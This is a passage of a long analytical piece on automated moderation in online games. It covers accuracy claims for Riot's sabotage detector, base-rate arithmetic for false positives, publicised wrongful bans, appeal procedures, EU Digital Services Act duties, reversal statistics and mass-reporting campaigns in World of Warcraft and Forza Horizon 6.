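The 99.95% accuracy figure is best treated as unconfirmed, because Smith names no Riot document or employee as its source. Riot Games gave no accuracy figure when it announced the detector in April 2025 or when it confirmed the tenfold rise later that year. The closest statement on record is from Leung-Harrison, who told Sheep Esports in 2026 that Riot was "aiming for an over 99% success rate", but this was a target for the software that can cut a ruined match short. Two weeks after the first article, Smith (2026), in *Riot's new League anti-griefing tools sound overdue*, listed detection accuracy among the numbers Riot might still publish, which would be odd if the company had already published it.

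Riot has made a similar claim, though. In MIT Technology Review's *A Video-Game Algorithm to Solve Online Abuse* (2015), Lin said the automated chat system had a "healthy 1 in 5,000 false-positive rate", which he credited to several systems checking one another. He did not say what the 5,000 were or how Riot identified the false positives. The same article put agreement between Tribunal juries and Riot's staff at 98%, although Lin had put it at about 80% two years earlier. Either agreement rose sharply or the two numbers measured different things.

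### A share of what?

Suppose, using invented figures, that a detector judges a million player-matches, each of them one player's part in one match. Players commit sabotage in 0.5% of these, or 5,000, and the detector catches 60% of those cases, which gives 3,000 correct bans. It could also wrongly ban a player in any of the 995,000 player-matches without sabotage.

If 99.95% is the share of innocent player-matches that the detector leaves alone, it wrongly flags the other 0.05%, or about 500. Riot would then issue 3,500 bans, and one in seven would be wrong. If 99.95% is instead the share of bans that are correct, only one or two wrongful bans accompany the 3,000 correct ones. The first reading therefore implies more than 300 times as many wrongful bans as the second.

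Textbook accuracy is the share of all judgements that are right, including decisions to do nothing. On these inputs, the detector cannot reach 99.95% by that measure, because it could make only 500 errors in a million judgements and it misses 2,000 saboteurs. Accuracy is also nearly useless for rare offences. If sabotage occurred in one player-match in 2,000, a program that never banned anybody would be 99.95% accurate.

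Leung-Harrison's target has the same ambiguity. If 99% of bans are correct, there are about 30 wrongful bans alongside the 3,000 correct ones. If the detector correctly clears 99% of innocent player-matches, it produces 9,950 wrongful bans, and about three bans in four are mistakes. He said Riot should be wrong in very few cases, so he presumably meant something close to the share of bans that are correct.

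The general rule needs three quantities. Let *p* be the base rate, *s* the share of offences that the detector catches, and *f* the false positive rate. Then

share of bans that are wrong = (1−*p*) × *f* / [*p* × *s* + (1−*p*) × *f*]

The next table keeps the detector the same, with *s* at 60% and *f* at 0.05%, and changes only how common sabotage is.

| Base rate of sabotage | Correct bans per million player-matches | Wrongful bans | Share of bans that are wrong |
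|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 600 | 500 | 45% |
| 0.5% | 3,000 | 498 | 14% |
| 2% | 12,000 | 490 | 4% |

The number of wrongful bans is almost the same in every row because nearly everyone is innocent, so only the number of correct bans changes much. If an operator reduced sabotage, a larger share of its bans would therefore fall on innocent players unless it also made the detector stricter. At a base rate of 0.5%, keeping wrongful bans to 1% of all bans would require flagging no more than about one in 33,000 innocent player-matches.

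In a post on scripting, the use of software that plays part of the game for its user, Riot Games pointed out that a player who reported everyone would catch every scripter, but that the precision of those reports (the share that are correct) would equal the scripting rate, which is below 0.25%. At least 399 of every 400 reports would be false.

### Which reading is plausible

Riot reported in 2014 that 27 million people played League of Legends each day. If each played one match a day, a false positive rate of 0.05% per match would produce more than 13,000 wrongful bans a day, or nearly five million a year. Complaints on that scale would be very hard to miss, so either the detector's actual false positive rate is far below 0.05% or Riot applies it to only a small share of matches.

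Applying the detector only to reported players would greatly reduce the share of bans that are wrongful. Suppose, as in the earlier example about witnesses, that someone reports 20% of saboteurs and 2% of innocent players. Of the million player-matches, the detector would examine 1,000 guilty ones and 19,900 innocent ones. It would issue 600 correct bans and 10 wrongful ones, so about one ban in 60 would be wrong instead of one in seven. However, it would miss four-fifths of the saboteurs it could have caught, because nobody reported them. The improvement also depends on the detector and the witnesses making different mistakes, and a beginner's repeated deaths can fool both.

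Riot can also raise precision by choosing easy cases. Leung-Harrison told Sheep Esports that the early-termination system would begin with conduct that everybody would recognise as ruining the match, such as selling every item and walking out of the base. He put the threshold at acts that cut a team's chance of winning to below 10%, or in some cases below 20%. He considered unusual styles, like that of Thebausffs, a streamer who dies very often but still wins, too subjective for a first version. A detector that acts only on blatant conduct could plausibly be right 99.95% of the time, but that record would not show how well it would handle the ambiguous cases Riot intends to add later.

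Riot could check the claim by having people review a random sample of bans. If the reviewers find no mistakes in *n* bans, Riot can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. To support an error rate of one in 2,000, they would have to review about 6,000 bans and find no mistakes. At five minutes each, the speed Chen and colleagues reached with their review tool, that would take 500 hours. This is about three months' work for one person, which a company that bans thousands of players can afford.

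Reviewer reliability is a harder problem. If two careful reviewers disagree about one ban in a hundred, their verdicts cannot establish an error rate of one in 2,000, because the disagreements would far outnumber the errors. Cheating is not much easier to judge by eye. In a post on scripting, Riot admits that it is becoming harder for a person to tell a professional player from a script that dodges with random delays.

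### Errors that came to light

Without a published error rate, the best evidence on wrongful bans comes from cases that operators admitted or players made public. Several concern cheating rather than conduct, but they show how automated judgement fails in unusual situations.

A very bad game is the most obvious cause of a wrongful ban. Riot banned Gorillajones123 after he died 21 times in 27 minutes. He had announced in May 2025 that he would quit his job to become a League professional. Dexerto's *Aspiring LoL pro got banned for inting* reports that matchmaking had put him in the jungle instead of his usual top lane, where his opponent camped in his territory and killed him repeatedly. A former professional jungler who reviewed the match found many mistakes but no sign that he had died on purpose. Gorillajones appealed, and Riot's analysts of top-level play agreed with him.

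Drew Levin, who announced the reversal, called the punishment "overly harsh" and promised a deeper review of the systems that rely on "KDA and excessive deaths" (KDA stands for kills, deaths and assists). His statement revealed part of what Riot otherwise keeps secret. It also suggests that a crude count of deaths still mattered in 2025, which is a problem because saboteurs had learned long before to keep their totals normal.

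Soon after Marvel Rivals was released in December 2024, NetEase's anti-cheat wrongly flagged and banned players who ran the game through compatibility programs such as CrossOver, which let a game work on an operating system its makers do not support. In January the company said it had identified and lifted these bans, according to *Marvel Rivals Responds To Recent Influx of False Bans* (Patrick, 2025). The anti-cheat probably flagged these players because compatibility programs, like some cheats, sit between the game and the computer.

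New game modes are another cause of false positives. In September 2025 Riot added an inactivity check to Arena, a League mode in which players fight in small teams, partly so that someone whose partner had left could get out of a hopeless match sooner. The check penalised people who were playing. A Riot developer, Mike Breese, admitted that the company had "dropped the ball", and Riot switched the check off, according to Kahlert (2025), in *Riot disables new arena afk detection after false positives*. Inactivity is supposed to be one of the simpler offences to detect because the operator need not judge intent, but Riot's check still misidentified it.

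The bans of League Classic testers in July 2026 look similar. GRYOnline.pl reported them as mass bans eight days before the launch, under a headline complaining that the moderators saw no problem. That is the testers' side, but the explanation offered, that new systems were judging an old game, is believable because Classic revives old versions of 60 characters (Haas, Earnest and Wen, 2026, *League of Legends Patch 26.15 Notes*).

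Combining detectors can also produce wrongful bans. During a Call of Duty beta, a public test before release, the anti-cheat system RICOCHET banned the professional player FormaL. His team, OpTic, complained that he had been banned "for playing too well". The company reversed the ban and blamed a "unique overlap between separate detections" (Parreno, 2026, *Call of Duty RICOCHET Team Just Admitted They Placed An Erroneous Player Ban*). It did not explain the overlap, but an invented example shows how one could arise. Suppose that two detectors each flag 1% of innocent players and that a ban requires both. If they err independently, they ban one innocent player in 10,000. But if both react to exceptional aim, an innocent player with exceptional aim triggers both, so the second detector adds no protection for the players most at risk of a wrongful ban.

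The last case may not have been a detection error. In October 2026 NetEase withdrew a wave of bans connected with mods, which are players' own modifications to a game, and restored the accounts (Webb, 2026, *NetEase Reverses Marvel Rivals Mod Ban Wave, Restores Accounts*). Webb did not know which mods were involved or whether NetEase had changed its detection. The software may have recognised the mods correctly, and NetEase may then have decided that the penalty was wrong. If so, a better detector would not have prevented the bans, because the mistake was in the rule or the punishment.

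| Case | Accounts affected | How it became public | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marvel Rivals, compatibility software | No count published | NetEase's message on the chat service Discord, which a player reposted | At most about four weeks |
| League, 21 deaths | One known | The player protested publicly and appealed | Until staff reviewed the match; Riot lifted the ban that day |
| League Arena, inactivity | No count published | Players complained, then a developer confirmed it | Riot had switched the check off by 11 September |
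| League Classic | "En masse", without a number | Testers complained | Unknown |
| Call of Duty beta | One known | His team posted about it | Short; the company says it reversed the ban quickly |
| Marvel Rivals, mods | No count published | Players disputed the ban wave | Unknown; NetEase had relented by 18 October |

The second column, which matters most for an error rate, is nearly empty. However, a figure exists for one older mistake. In 2010 Valve reportedly banned about 12,000 Modern Warfare 2 players in error. If that count is right, it shows that an average error rate can mislead, because a single fault can produce thousands of wrongful bans at once. A system that is 99.95% right for months may still be badly wrong for a week.

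Wrongful bans also do more harm than they used to. In 2026 Riot began applying a penalty on one account to the same person's other accounts, which stops offenders from switching accounts to keep playing. Inven Global reports that each penalty now suspends an average of 1.3 further accounts. If wrongly banned players own as many accounts as actual offenders, each mistake suspends 2.3 accounts on average and leaves the player with none to use while they appeal.

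### Protests that outsiders cannot settle

Players who protest a ban are not a random sample of banned players, and many of them are guilty. Some lie, and others believe that what they did was allowed. Operators therefore have reason to distrust complaints, but how much they should distrust them depends on the error rate of their bans, which they do not publish.

Suppose that, in the earlier example of a million player-matches, 80% of wrongly banned players protest and 20% of rightly banned ones do. If the detector bans 500 innocent players and 3,000 guilty ones, 400 innocent and 600 guilty players protest, and an operator who dismissed every protest would be wrong two times in five. If it bans only one or two innocent players and the same 3,000 guilty ones, only about one protest in 500 is justified. An operator cannot defend its error rate by arguing that protesters are usually guilty,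 because whether that is true depends on the error rate.

A dispute from October 2026 shows how little an outsider can learn from one player's protest against a ban. According to TechSpot's *A Riot ban followed a used Ryzen CPU to its new owner*, a Reddit user said that Riot had banned them from Valorant as soon as they started a match with a second-hand processor. Supposedly, a previous owner had cheated and Riot's hardware ban had stayed with the processor. Kotzer (2026) presented this as fact in *Valorant Player Banned Due To Previous CPU Owner's Cheating Ways*. Later the same day, Litchfield (2026) reported in *Valorant player claims to have inherited hardware ban through secondhand CPU* that the head of Riot's anti-cheat team disputed parts of the account. The story is possible in principle, since a ban on a device can remain after the device is sold. But an outsider cannot check it,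 because only Riot can see what its software recorded and only the player knows what was on the computer.

Companies say they withhold the evidence to protect their detection methods. In 2018 Riot Games wrote that its anti-cheat staff often stay silent to hide these methods and to avoid publicizing cheat sellers. Riot keeps its sabotage criteria secret for much the same reasons. But the company also wrote in *Riot's Approach to Anti-Cheat* that it does not think effectiveness depends solely on secrecy.

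The argument for secrecy applies much more strongly to the detection criteria than to the error rate. Learning that, say, one ban in 500 is mistaken would not help a saboteur avoid a ban. Publishing the share of offences that the detector misses might encourage some people to take the risk, but Riot could publish the share of wrongful bans without revealing that figure. Its silence about wrongful bans is therefore harder to justify, unless the rate is worse than players suppose or nobody has measured it.

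Courts may eventually force companies to disclose more about their errors. The American law firm Fenwick warned games companies in May 2026 that people who sue over automated moderation may demand internal discussions of false positives, enforcement figures and details of how detection works. It also advised companies to consider how long they keep moderation records. A company that deletes them quickly could not later work out its own error rate.

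### Whose errors become known

The errors in the table became public either because the player had a team or a following, or because many players were affected at once and could compare their cases and find something in common. FormaL had a professional team behind him, and Gorillajones had an audience and well-known people in the League community following his attempt to turn professional. Parreno asks whether Call of Duty would have reversed the ban in the same way for someone who did not stream.

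The number of unpublicised wrongful bans behind each publicised one depends on what caused the mistake. Suppose that one player in 10,000 is famous enough for a complaint to reach the press. If all players are equally likely to be wrongly banned, each publicised case implies about 10,000 others. Streamers play far more than most people and attract more reports, so they may be at greater risk. If they are ten times as likely to be wrongly banned, the number falls to about 1,000. If the detectors reacted to FormaL's skill, hardly anyone else could have triggered them, and his case may imply almost no others. These figures are guesses, and they span several orders of magnitude.

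Press coverage also distorts the picture in the other direction. Journalists rarely write about saboteurs who deserved their bans, so people who follow the news see mostly the mistakes. Half a dozen errors in two years would be a very good record for systems that issue millions of penalties, if those were the only errors.

Operators repair the errors they hear about, so errors that affect isolated players are more likely to go uncorrected. When a fault catches every CrossOver user or every Arena player, the victims find one another, and the company can fix the fault and restore all the accounts. A support player with an unusual style, or someone whose self-description triggers a chat filter, has no such group, and to customer service staff their appeal looks just like a guilty player's. Wrongful short penalties are the least likely to be discovered, since a three-day suspension may end before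 anyone reads the complaint.

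## Appeals and outside review

A wrongly banned player who has no public following, and whose case is unlike anyone else's, can usually only appeal to the operator. How much an appeal helps depends on what the operator tells the player about the case and on whether the reviewer reconsiders it from scratch or just confirms the first decision.

### One appeal, usually to a person

Epic Games, the company behind Fortnite, tells penalised players the type and length of their penalty. They can appeal each penalty once, usually at any time while it is in force. A human moderator then upholds the penalty, lifts it or replaces it with a more suitable one, which the player cannot appeal.

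Other operators publish similar rules with different limits. Electronic Arts' *EA Player Safety Transparency Report* (2026) covers chat, names and images in all the company's games, and Netflix's *Games Moderation Appeals* covers the mobile and television games included with a Netflix subscription. Microsoft promises human reviewers on its *Appeals* page for Xbox, and Windows Report's third-party *Xbox Case Review Guide* describes the limits. PlayStation has a help page on permanent suspensions. Riot Games' *Illegal Content* describes a special route for players in the EU and the UK.

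| Operator | What the player learns | Appeals allowed | Who decides the appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic Games | Type and length of the penalty; progress of the appeal | One per penalty | A human moderator |
| Electronic Arts | The rule and why the content broke it; a history of penalties | No limit stated | The moderation team |
| Netflix | Whatever the original message contained | One per penalty, with a final answer in about three working days | The moderation team |
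| Microsoft, for Xbox | A notice that explains how to appeal | One per penalty, but none for a 24-hour suspension | Human reviewers |
| PlayStation | Not stated | One, for permanent suspensions less than six months old | Not stated |
| Riot Games, illegal content only | Not stated | No limit stated | Not stated |

Refusing appeals against short suspensions saves work, but it leaves mistaken suspensions on players' records, which can make their next penalty heavier. Some games also don't allow appeals from people banned for serious or repeated cheating, according to Video Games Europe.

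Epic, EA and Netflix do not promise players a copy of the evidence. EA's moderators give further details when they answer an appeal, but Netflix warns that its support staff have no information beyond the original message and cannot answer questions about it. A player accused of abusive chat may at least remember what they typed, but one accused of losing on purpose has to rebut a conclusion about their intentions without knowing what evidence supports it.

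### Identical refusals

Many players doubt that anybody reads their appeals. In *Apex ban appeals are a Joke*, a post on EA's forum, SadPotatoX complains about bans from the shooter Apex Legends for "gameplay enhancement", which presumably means using cheating software. SadPotatoX says EA banned another player and deducted rank points for the same supposed offence, then lifted the ban but kept the deduction. Two appeals against the deduction reportedly received the same standard refusal.

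This account is second-hand, and identical wording does not prove that software made the decision. A company that refuses tens of thousands of appeals a year will reuse its text even if staff read each appeal carefully. The rank penalty that stayed in place is better evidence that something went wrong, though separate teams may handle bans and rank points without checking each other's work.

Jez Corden reports in Windows Central's *Xbox's automated 'moderation' systems are pathetic and need to be scrapped* that Xbox suspended a user for two months for writing "Free Company" in a post looking for other players. A free company is a guild in Final Fantasy XIV. Square Enix, the game's publisher, says on its *Online Safety* page that it does no automated moderation in the game, so players on Xbox are subject to two enforcers with different methods. Square Enix could not have lifted this suspension,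 because Xbox had imposed it.

Xbox reported about 86,000 successful appeals in 2025, so Corden's claim that Xbox users have no real path to appeal unless they are well known is too strong, at least for that year. He is more convincing about how quickly appeals are handled and how much attention they get, since players with an audience can get a journalist to contact the company for them.

Operators disclose little about their decisions, partly to protect their detectors, but Fenwick's *AI Moderation and Anti-Cheat Systems* (2026) warns that players who cannot see how a decision was made are more likely to think it arbitrary. Protecting detectors is a weak reason to hide which match or message a case concerns, since the accused player would normally know about it already. The main exception is details that would reveal who filed the report.

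Most of these companies cannot convincingly blame cost for cursory reviews. EA received 92,459 appeals in 2025. At five minutes each, they would take about 7,700 hours, or the work of four or five full-time reviewers. At 20 minutes each, EA would need about 17 full-time reviewers.

### Making appeals cost some effort

Moderators of communities on the discussion site Reddit have a harder problem, because they are unpaid and receive many appeals. In 2021 they permanently banned more than 4.9 million users. If only 5% of those users had appealed, there would have been about 245,000 appeals. *AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023) describes interviews and design sessions in which moderators complained that appeals took seconds to send but much longer to investigate, and that many contained insults.

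The researchers responded with a program that keeps an appeal out of the moderators' inbox until the banned user fills in a form. The form asks users to copy out the reason for the ban, explain what they did and why, and say how they would behave in future. They must also identify which of five sample comments the community would allow. Once they finish, a human moderator sees the appeal with a summary of the answers and decides it.

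Atreja and colleagues tested the program for four months in 2022 on r/pics, a picture-sharing community of more than 29 million users. They randomly assigned people who appealed either to the form or to Reddit's normal process. About 70% of those who got the form abandoned their appeals, including 91% of those who had written abusive ones. Moderators therefore saw only about 30% of the appeals in that group but granted roughly as many as in the other group.

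The result suggests that most of the abandoned appeals would have failed anyway. It does not show that those appeals lacked merit, because the measure of success was whether moderators granted the appeal, and moderators were looking for signs that users understood the rules and regretted breaking them. A wrongly banned user who truthfully answers "I did nothing wrong" may therefore look like a bad candidate for a second chance.

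A game operator could keep the useful part of the idea by asking for facts. Someone banned for sabotage could name the match and explain what they were trying to do at the time. This is easier for a player who had a plan than for one who was feeding. It would work only if the operator told players which match led to the ban and they read the message. In a pilot of the Reddit program, 11 of the 34 people who completed the form said they did not know why they had been banned, although the ban message gave the reason.

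Appeals can also affect whether people consider a decision fair, whether or not they win. Atreja and colleagues review earlier research on social media, in which users described appealing as "speaking into a void" and often asked for a human reviewer, and many did not know what to write. When Vaccaro and colleagues compared different appeal processes in an online experiment, participants rated none of them fairer than the others. The cases were hypothetical, and every participant lost, whatever they wrote. This is some evidence that a better procedure does little to console people who lose, but the experiment did not test procedures that could change the outcome. These studies concern social media, where a banned user can often see the offending post. Banned players often have less information about why they were banned, so the experiment may understate how much an explanation matters to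 them.

### What European law requires, and of whom

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) made it a legal duty for services that store users' content to give reasons when they remove content or restrict an account because of that content. The service must state the facts it relied on, the rule it applied and whether it used automated tools.

Online platforms, which also spread users' content to the public, must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision, and they may not decide those complaints by software alone. A user who is still dissatisfied can take the dispute to a certified outside body, whose decision is not binding. Small companies are exempt from most of these platform duties.

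Companies must also publish yearly figures on their moderation, including indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools. The Act does not say how to calculate the error rate. An operator could use the share of flags that a reviewer rejects or the share of all decisions that an appeal reverses, and the two figures could be very different. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA* (2026), companies had to publish the first reports in a common format by late February 2026. The format includes the number of complaints that led to a reversal (Creatives Unite, *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*).

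How much of this protects a player depends on how the law classifies the game. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights (2025) argues that games are hosting services, and that multiplayer games in which people can share information publicly are online platforms. But Privacy-Web and the law firm Michalsons treat in-game chat as a "conduit" that only transmits messages. Conduits have only basic duties, such as publishing their moderation rules and a yearly report, so under this classification a player banned for chat might have no legal right to reasons or a complaint procedure.

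Companies also classify themselves differently under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). Riot Games describes itself as a hosting service, which would oblige it to give reasons but not to run a complaint system. Epic Games' *DSA Transparency Report* and the *EU Digital Services Act* page of FACEIT, which organises competitive matches, cite both the general reporting article and the one for online platforms. Activision's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA) Transparency Report 2025*, which covers Call of Duty, cites only the general article. In *Changes We’re Making as The Digital Services Act (DSA) Takes Effect*, Roblox promises European users six months to appeal and access to outside dispute bodies, which only online platforms must provide. Classification can determine which rules cover most of a company's appeals. The *Digital Services Act* page of Unity, which makes software for building games,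 lists 4 complaints under its online platforms and 615 appeals under its other services.

Esports Legal News (2025) presents the Act as covering bans on services such as Fortnite and Steam, which is probably right for bans over names, images or user-made levels. Video Games Europe gives the example of suspensions that address illegal content, but the Act also covers content that only breaks a company's own rules. This matters because 99% of platforms' moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced their own terms, according to the European Commission.

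Bans for how someone plays probably fall outside these duties. The duty to give reasons covers information that users provide, whereas dying on purpose is conduct in a match. Epic Games takes a similar view of cheating and omits those penalties from its report. If other operators treat sabotage the same way, players will have the least legal protection in the cases that software is most likely to misjudge.

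### Counting reversals

The largest published counts of appeals from games companies come from Roblox, Xbox and EA. Roblox's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers European users only. The Xbox figures come from Microsoft's report, as summarised in Pure Xbox's *Xbox Reveals Safety Data For 2025* (2026). For comparison, Kieran Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the results for the very large platforms, such as TikTok and Facebook. The table counts partial reversals as reversals.

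| Company or group | What users appealed against | Appeals | Reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EA, 2025 | Penalties for chat, names and images, and filtering decisions | 92,459 | 2,004 | 2.2% |
| Roblox, EU, 2025 | Account suspensions and terminations | 2,755,763 | 295,630 | 10.7% |
| Xbox, 2025 | Bans and other penalties | 332,000 | About 86,000 | 26% |
| Roblox, EU, 2025 | Content removals | 374,241 | 120,673 | 32% |
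| Very large platforms, EU, second half of 2025 | All kinds of decision | 45.3 million | 17.7 million | 39% |

None of these figures separates bans for sabotage from other bans. Sony Interactive Entertainment's *PlayStation Safety Report* (2026) describes wider access to appeals but does not give the number of appeals or reversals.

The reversal rate in the last column covers only decisions that players appealed, so it may differ from the error rate for all decisions, although Maynard calls it the closest thing to an error rate that the Act provides. Suppose an operator issues 10,000 bans, players appeal 2,000 of them and reviewers reverse 100. The operator then knows that at least 1% of its bans were wrong. If the players who did not appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did, the total is 500, or 5%.

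The true number could be below 500, because innocent players are probably more likely to appeal than guilty ones. It could also be much higher, because reviewers miss mistakes. If they catch only one wrongful ban in ten, there were 1,000 wrongful bans among those 2,000 appeals alone. If reviewers merely repeat the first decision, a low number of reversals is not evidence that the bans were correct.

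EA's figures resemble the example. If all its appeals concerned penalties, players appealed about 19% of the 476,541 penalties EA issued in 2025, and EA reversed 0.4% of all penalties. If half of all wrongly penalised players appealed and reviewers recognised half of those cases, EA issued about 8,000 wrongful penalties, or 1.7% of the total. If only a fifth appealed and reviewers recognised a fifth of those cases, it issued about 50,000, or more than 10%. The published figures are consistent with both estimates.

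For the same reason, Xbox's 26% does not mean that its first decisions are twelve times worse than EA's. EA says that people review every report that may lead to a penalty, so an appeal is a second human review. Xbox (2026) relies on AI to spot problems quickly and on people to judge the complex ones, so some of its appeals may bring the first human review, which should correct more mistakes. EA's total also includes appeals against filtered text, and its filters blocked about 463 million pieces of text in 2025. Differences in who appeals may also explain some of the gap.

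A platform may also reverse a penalty out of leniency. Roblox considers the severity of the offence and the user's behaviour on the platform when it reviews an appeal. It might therefore grant a guilty player's appeal because of a clean record, or reject an innocent player's because of several old offences.

Roblox's total also doesn't show what share of penalties users contested. European users filed 2.76 million appeals over their accounts, but Roblox suspended or terminated only about 600,000 accounts on its own initiative. The second figure excludes penalties that followed users' reports, and some people may have appealed more than once.

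Roblox has also become less clear about who decides those appeals. Its *2024 Digital Services Act Transparency Report* stated that moderators evaluated them. The 2025 report lists the same considerations without mentioning who weighs them, so readers cannot tell how many appeals a person considered. It gives a median decision time of under an hour, but that speed does not prove that software decides. At five minutes each, the year's 3.13 million European appeals would occupy about 145 full-time reviewers, and Roblox has thousands of moderators.

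Operators could learn how good their reviewers are by testing them on cases whose answer they already know. When a company discovers, as NetEase did, that a detector has wrongly banned a group of players, it can count how many of them had already appealed and been refused. If reviewers refused nearly all of those appeals, a low reversal rate is not good evidence that the company's bans are correct.

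### Outside the company

Few players take a dispute to an outside body. Roblox received 247 such cases in 2025, one for every 12,700 appeals. Its 2024 report counted 34 but left out duplicates and inadmissible cases. Epic received none between February 2024 and February 2025. According to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), that body covers Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube, so a player would have to find another that accepts disputes about games.

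Outside bodies reversed, at least in part, 27 of the 89 Roblox decisions they ruled on (30%). The very large platforms lost 85.5% of their disputes in the second half of 2025. Roblox's decisions may have been better, but its figure excludes cases in which it gave way before the ruling, and people who take a dispute this far are unlikely to be typical in either group. The reversals may occur because stronger cases survive to this stage, as Maynard notes, or because the companies' own reviewers are too lenient towards their employers.

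Even a player who wins an appeal may gain little. The median Roblox case took 43 days, so a one-week suspension would have ended long before the ruling. The rulings are also not binding, and Roblox reports that it implemented 51.9% of outcomes.

European players can also use data protection law, which entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Some PlayStation users say such requests led Sony to lift their bans, according to Notebookcheck. These claims come from forum posts, and the law does not oblige a company to reverse a ban because someone asked for their data. A request may work because an employee has to open the player's file to answer it.

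Courts have rarely been a practical remedy. In 2009 a federal court in California dismissed a suit by Erik Estavillo, whom Sony had banned from the PlayStation Network over his behaviour in the shooter Resistance: Fall of Man. Estavillo argued that the ban violated his right to free speech, but the court held that this right restrains the government, not a private company. More recently, a British Call of Duty player reportedly got a ban lifted after about two years of effort. The report is unconfirmed, and if true it would mainly show how persistent a player has to be.

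The law firm Fenwick expects more lawsuits over bans because they now cost some players money. Streamers can lose income, competitive players can lose their place in tournaments, and others can lose collections they have spent years buying. The firm advises companies to check that people meaningfully review enforcement decisions, that rules are applied consistently, and that their terms of service accurately describe how they use automation. Its article cites no suit that a player has won, and the firm advises games companies, so it benefits when they worry about litigation. Its reasoning is still plausible, since a professional player can put a figure on lost earnings, and a company that promised human review would have to show that it took place.

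## How players turn enforcement to their own ends

A penalty that takes money or rank from one player can benefit that player's rivals. Some players therefore try to get innocent people punished, usually by organizing a group to report them. Others try to keep offending without being penalized, or return on another account after a ban. Players often accuse one another of both, but operators have confirmed few of the accusations.

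### Muting people with reports

In the early years of Dota 2, Valve's software automatically muted players who received enough reports for abusive communication. Valve said this had greatly reduced abuse, but Blackburn and Kwak noted in 2014 that players said abuse continued and that people were using reports to mute the innocent. Both accounts could be true, because even muting players at random would reduce abuse by silencing some abusive ones. A fall in abuse therefore does not show that the software muted the right people.

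Blizzard's online role-playing game World of Warcraft has a similar automatic step. According to a user in the Blizzard forum thread *What Is Blizzard's Policy Re: Mass-Report Exploit Used As Threat?*, if enough different accounts report a player within a short time, the software "squelches" that player until a game master can review the case. Blizzard introduced this to stop spammers who advertise gold for sale, and has never said how many reports it takes. A game master must read the logs before imposing a lasting penalty, such as a silence that usually starts at 24 hours.

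The best evidence that the number of reports alone could mute someone comes from a 2016 stunt by the streamer Asmongold. He arranged for his followers to report him for abusive language after he said "I love World of Warcraft", and the software muted him. A player in the thread *Questions about mass reporting* says Blizzard overturned the mute on appeal and then suspended him for abusing the reporting system. The account is second-hand, but the case is unusually clear because everyone involved knew he was innocent.

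Recent accusations of mass reporting concern boosters, who sell help with difficult content for gold or real money. In July 2026 a player called Dleduc was forming groups for timed dungeons when a booster offered to carry him through for a fee. Dleduc told him to get a real job. According to PC Games' *WoW* (2026), a German magazine article, the booster then allegedly used dozens of accounts to report him, and the resulting mutes stopped him from finding teammates. Blizzard reviewed the first penalty and withdrew it, but another followed immediately.

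PC Games warns that Dleduc may have exaggerated and that there may have been other incidents. It also finds the story odd because Blizzard has repeatedly said that only staff impose such penalties, apart from rare short mutes. The squelch could explain the discrepancy. If staff take 20 hours to review each mute and the players reporting someone need one hour to trigger the next, their target is muted about 95% of the time, even though no employee has found him guilty.

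In August, players accused boosters more broadly of getting people who help others for free banned, as GRY-Online.pl's *Gracze WoW-a pomagający innym za darmo padają ofiarami banów* reported. The motive is plausible, since free help takes away customers. But helpers who advertise often enough may also annoy strangers into reporting them for spam, without anyone organising it. In the thread about Blizzard's policy, another forum user claimed that people sell mass reporting and that staff reviews have become a rubber stamp. Blizzard's reversal of Dleduc's first penalty is some evidence against the second claim, at least in his case.

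### The Forza Horizon 6 dispute

Forza Horizon 6, a racing game by Playground Games, lets players decorate cars and share the designs. Some follow the Japanese tradition of itasha, cars covered with characters from anime, manga and video games. In July 2026 popular itasha creators were taking down their work and saying the game had barred them from sharing it. Designs from car-parts manufacturers disappeared too, so players suspected that software was removing anything that drew enough reports. In September, *They don't respect Japanese culture at all* (Zotomayor, 2026) reported another wave of bans in Japan, which players blamed on mass reporting.

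Playground updated its code of conduct on 24 September and said that a human moderator reviews each reported design, and that the number of reports affects neither the decision nor the design's place in the queue (Zotomayor, *Amid "itasha" ban controversy, Forza Horizon 6 devs say moderation is handled by humans*, 2026). First offenders normally get a warning and repeat offenders get increasingly long suspensions, but explicit images can bring an immediate permanent ban.

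In November Playground published figures for 16 September to 15 October, which Stewart (2026) summarises in *Is Forza Horizon 6 Banning Itasha Skins?* Players made 12.5 million creations and reported 14,000 of them. Playground took action over sexual content in 3% of the reported cases, issuing 250 warnings, 90 suspensions and 60 permanent bans. The claim that people review every report is believable at this volume, since 14,000 reports at five minutes each would occupy about seven full-time moderators for a month.

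The 12.5 million figure is less informative about how itasha creators fared. Playground's support pages count tuning setups and garage layouts as player creations, and those can hardly be sexual. If the November figure includes them, moderators could have penalised a far higher share of itasha than the total suggests. According to GameBusiness.jp's *『Forza Horizon 6』痛車BAN騒動、開発元がルールの明確化と異議申し立ての改善を約束* (2026), Playground said it did not intend the figures to play down the effect on punished players, and acknowledged that one wrong decision matters a great deal to someone who has spent hours on a design.

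Reporting campaigns can also do harm in a system that ignores the number of reports, because reports still determine which designs a moderator sees. Suppose two styles have 1,000 designs each, and 5% of each style breaks the rules. Moderators catch every violation they see and wrongly penalise 2% of the acceptable designs they review. If a group reports every design in the first style, moderators penalise 69 creators, 19 of them innocent. If players report only ten random designs in the second style, moderators will probably penalise one creator at most.

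The group could succeed without lying, because Playground applies one standard everywhere, set for the youngest audience in any region. The game is rated for everyone in North America but for ages 12 and up in Japan, so the group could report designs that suit the Japanese rating but break Playground's standard. GameBusiness.jp reports that Playground acknowledged that this standard causes problems for itasha, where cultural context matters.

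Rivals could also gain from a report that moderators reject. A creator's rank depends on downloads and likes, and a high rank earns up to 200,000 extra credits when the creator sells a car with their own design. According to Forza Support's *Forza Horizon 6 Creative Hub FAQ*, Playground occasionally hides a design while moderators review it. An innocent creator would get the design back with its earlier statistics, but without the downloads it missed during the review.

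Playground has denied that AI or the number of reports decides cases. It has confirmed that its rules cover private designs, which fits players' claims that it banned people for designs they had never shared. It remains an allegation that anyone organised the reports.

### Provoking a real offence

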